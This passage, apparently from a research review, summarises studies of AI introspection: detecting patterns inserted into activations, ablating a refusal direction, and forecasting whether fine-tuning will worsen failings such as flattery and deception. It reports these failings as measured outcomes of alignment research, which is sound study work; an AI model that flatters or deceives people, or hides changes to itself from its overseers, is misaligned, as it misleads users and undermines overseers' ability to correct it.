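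*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to a particular stage of training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported an insertion about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In a second model, whose developers had published a version from each stage, the ability to tell the difference appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Inside Gemma, certain features respond to an inserted pattern and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". Some of Gemma's failures to report an insertion seem to come from learned reluctance. Removing the direction in its activations associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%.

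An agent that detects only that something has changed could stop and call for an inspection, but it couldn't judge whether the change is good. It may not be able to resist the change either. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which models trained to detect patterns inserted into their activations were still influenced by them. Fine-tuning may be harder to notice than an insertion, because an inserted pattern doesn't fit the rest of the conversation, whereas the activations after fine-tuning are what the new weights normally produce.

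### Forecasting the next change

Models can learn to predict how editing a prompt would change their answers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training made models better at predicting whether their answer would change if a hint were removed. This is close to predicting changes in themselves, but editing a prompt changes the input, not the weights, so the models are still predicting their present policy.

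In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, then measured how often each model chose a bad answer in multiple-choice tests of 16 failings, such as flattery or deception. The forecaster had to estimate the probability that a given dataset would make a given model clearly worse on one of these failings. It saw 100 examples from the dataset, a description of the model that included its failure rate before fine-tuning, and some of the test questions.

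The score in the table below is the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the failing increased than to one in which it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The test covered the five most capable of the 17 models.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model that is about to change | 0.448 |
| The best frontier model, with the same instructions | 0.653 |
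| An open model trained on the results of earlier runs | 0.682 |
| A simple formula fitted to four measurements | 0.801 |

The formula's four measurements are how often the failing appeared in other runs, how strongly the data push towards it, how broadly they push towards bad behaviour in general, and how often the model already fails. An AI system supplies the second and third by reading the data.

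So the models were slightly worse than guessing at predicting their own future. Chen and colleagues caution that the models may just be poor forecasters rather than lack self-knowledge, since they were weaker than the frontier models in the comparison. A fair test would follow Binder's design and compare each model's forecast with that of another equally capable model predicting the same change.

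Self-knowledge might not help much here. The training data mattered more than which model was trained, and an outsider can read the data just as well. A model's present behaviour was also a bad guide. Its failure rate before fine-tuning, used alone, scored only 0.410. Even a model that knew its present behaviour perfectly would have needed some understanding of how training generalises.

A general theory of training can also mislead a forecaster. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models saw the first part of a training run's error curve and predicted the rest. On runs that went through the same data several times, Claude Opus 5 did much worse when it also received the run's details. It typically predicted 2.71 times the improvement that followed, and 43 of its 47 explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting. With the curve alone, only 2 did. GPT-5.6 Sol made better use of the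 same details. The runs belonged to other systems, so the models had no private information that could have corrected their predictions.

The network may still contain information about its own future that it can't report. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that a model's activations before fine-tuning can help predict its alignment afterwards, but a program outside the model has to read them. Chen and colleagues could not read the activations of many of the models they tested, because the companies that own those models don't give outsiders access.
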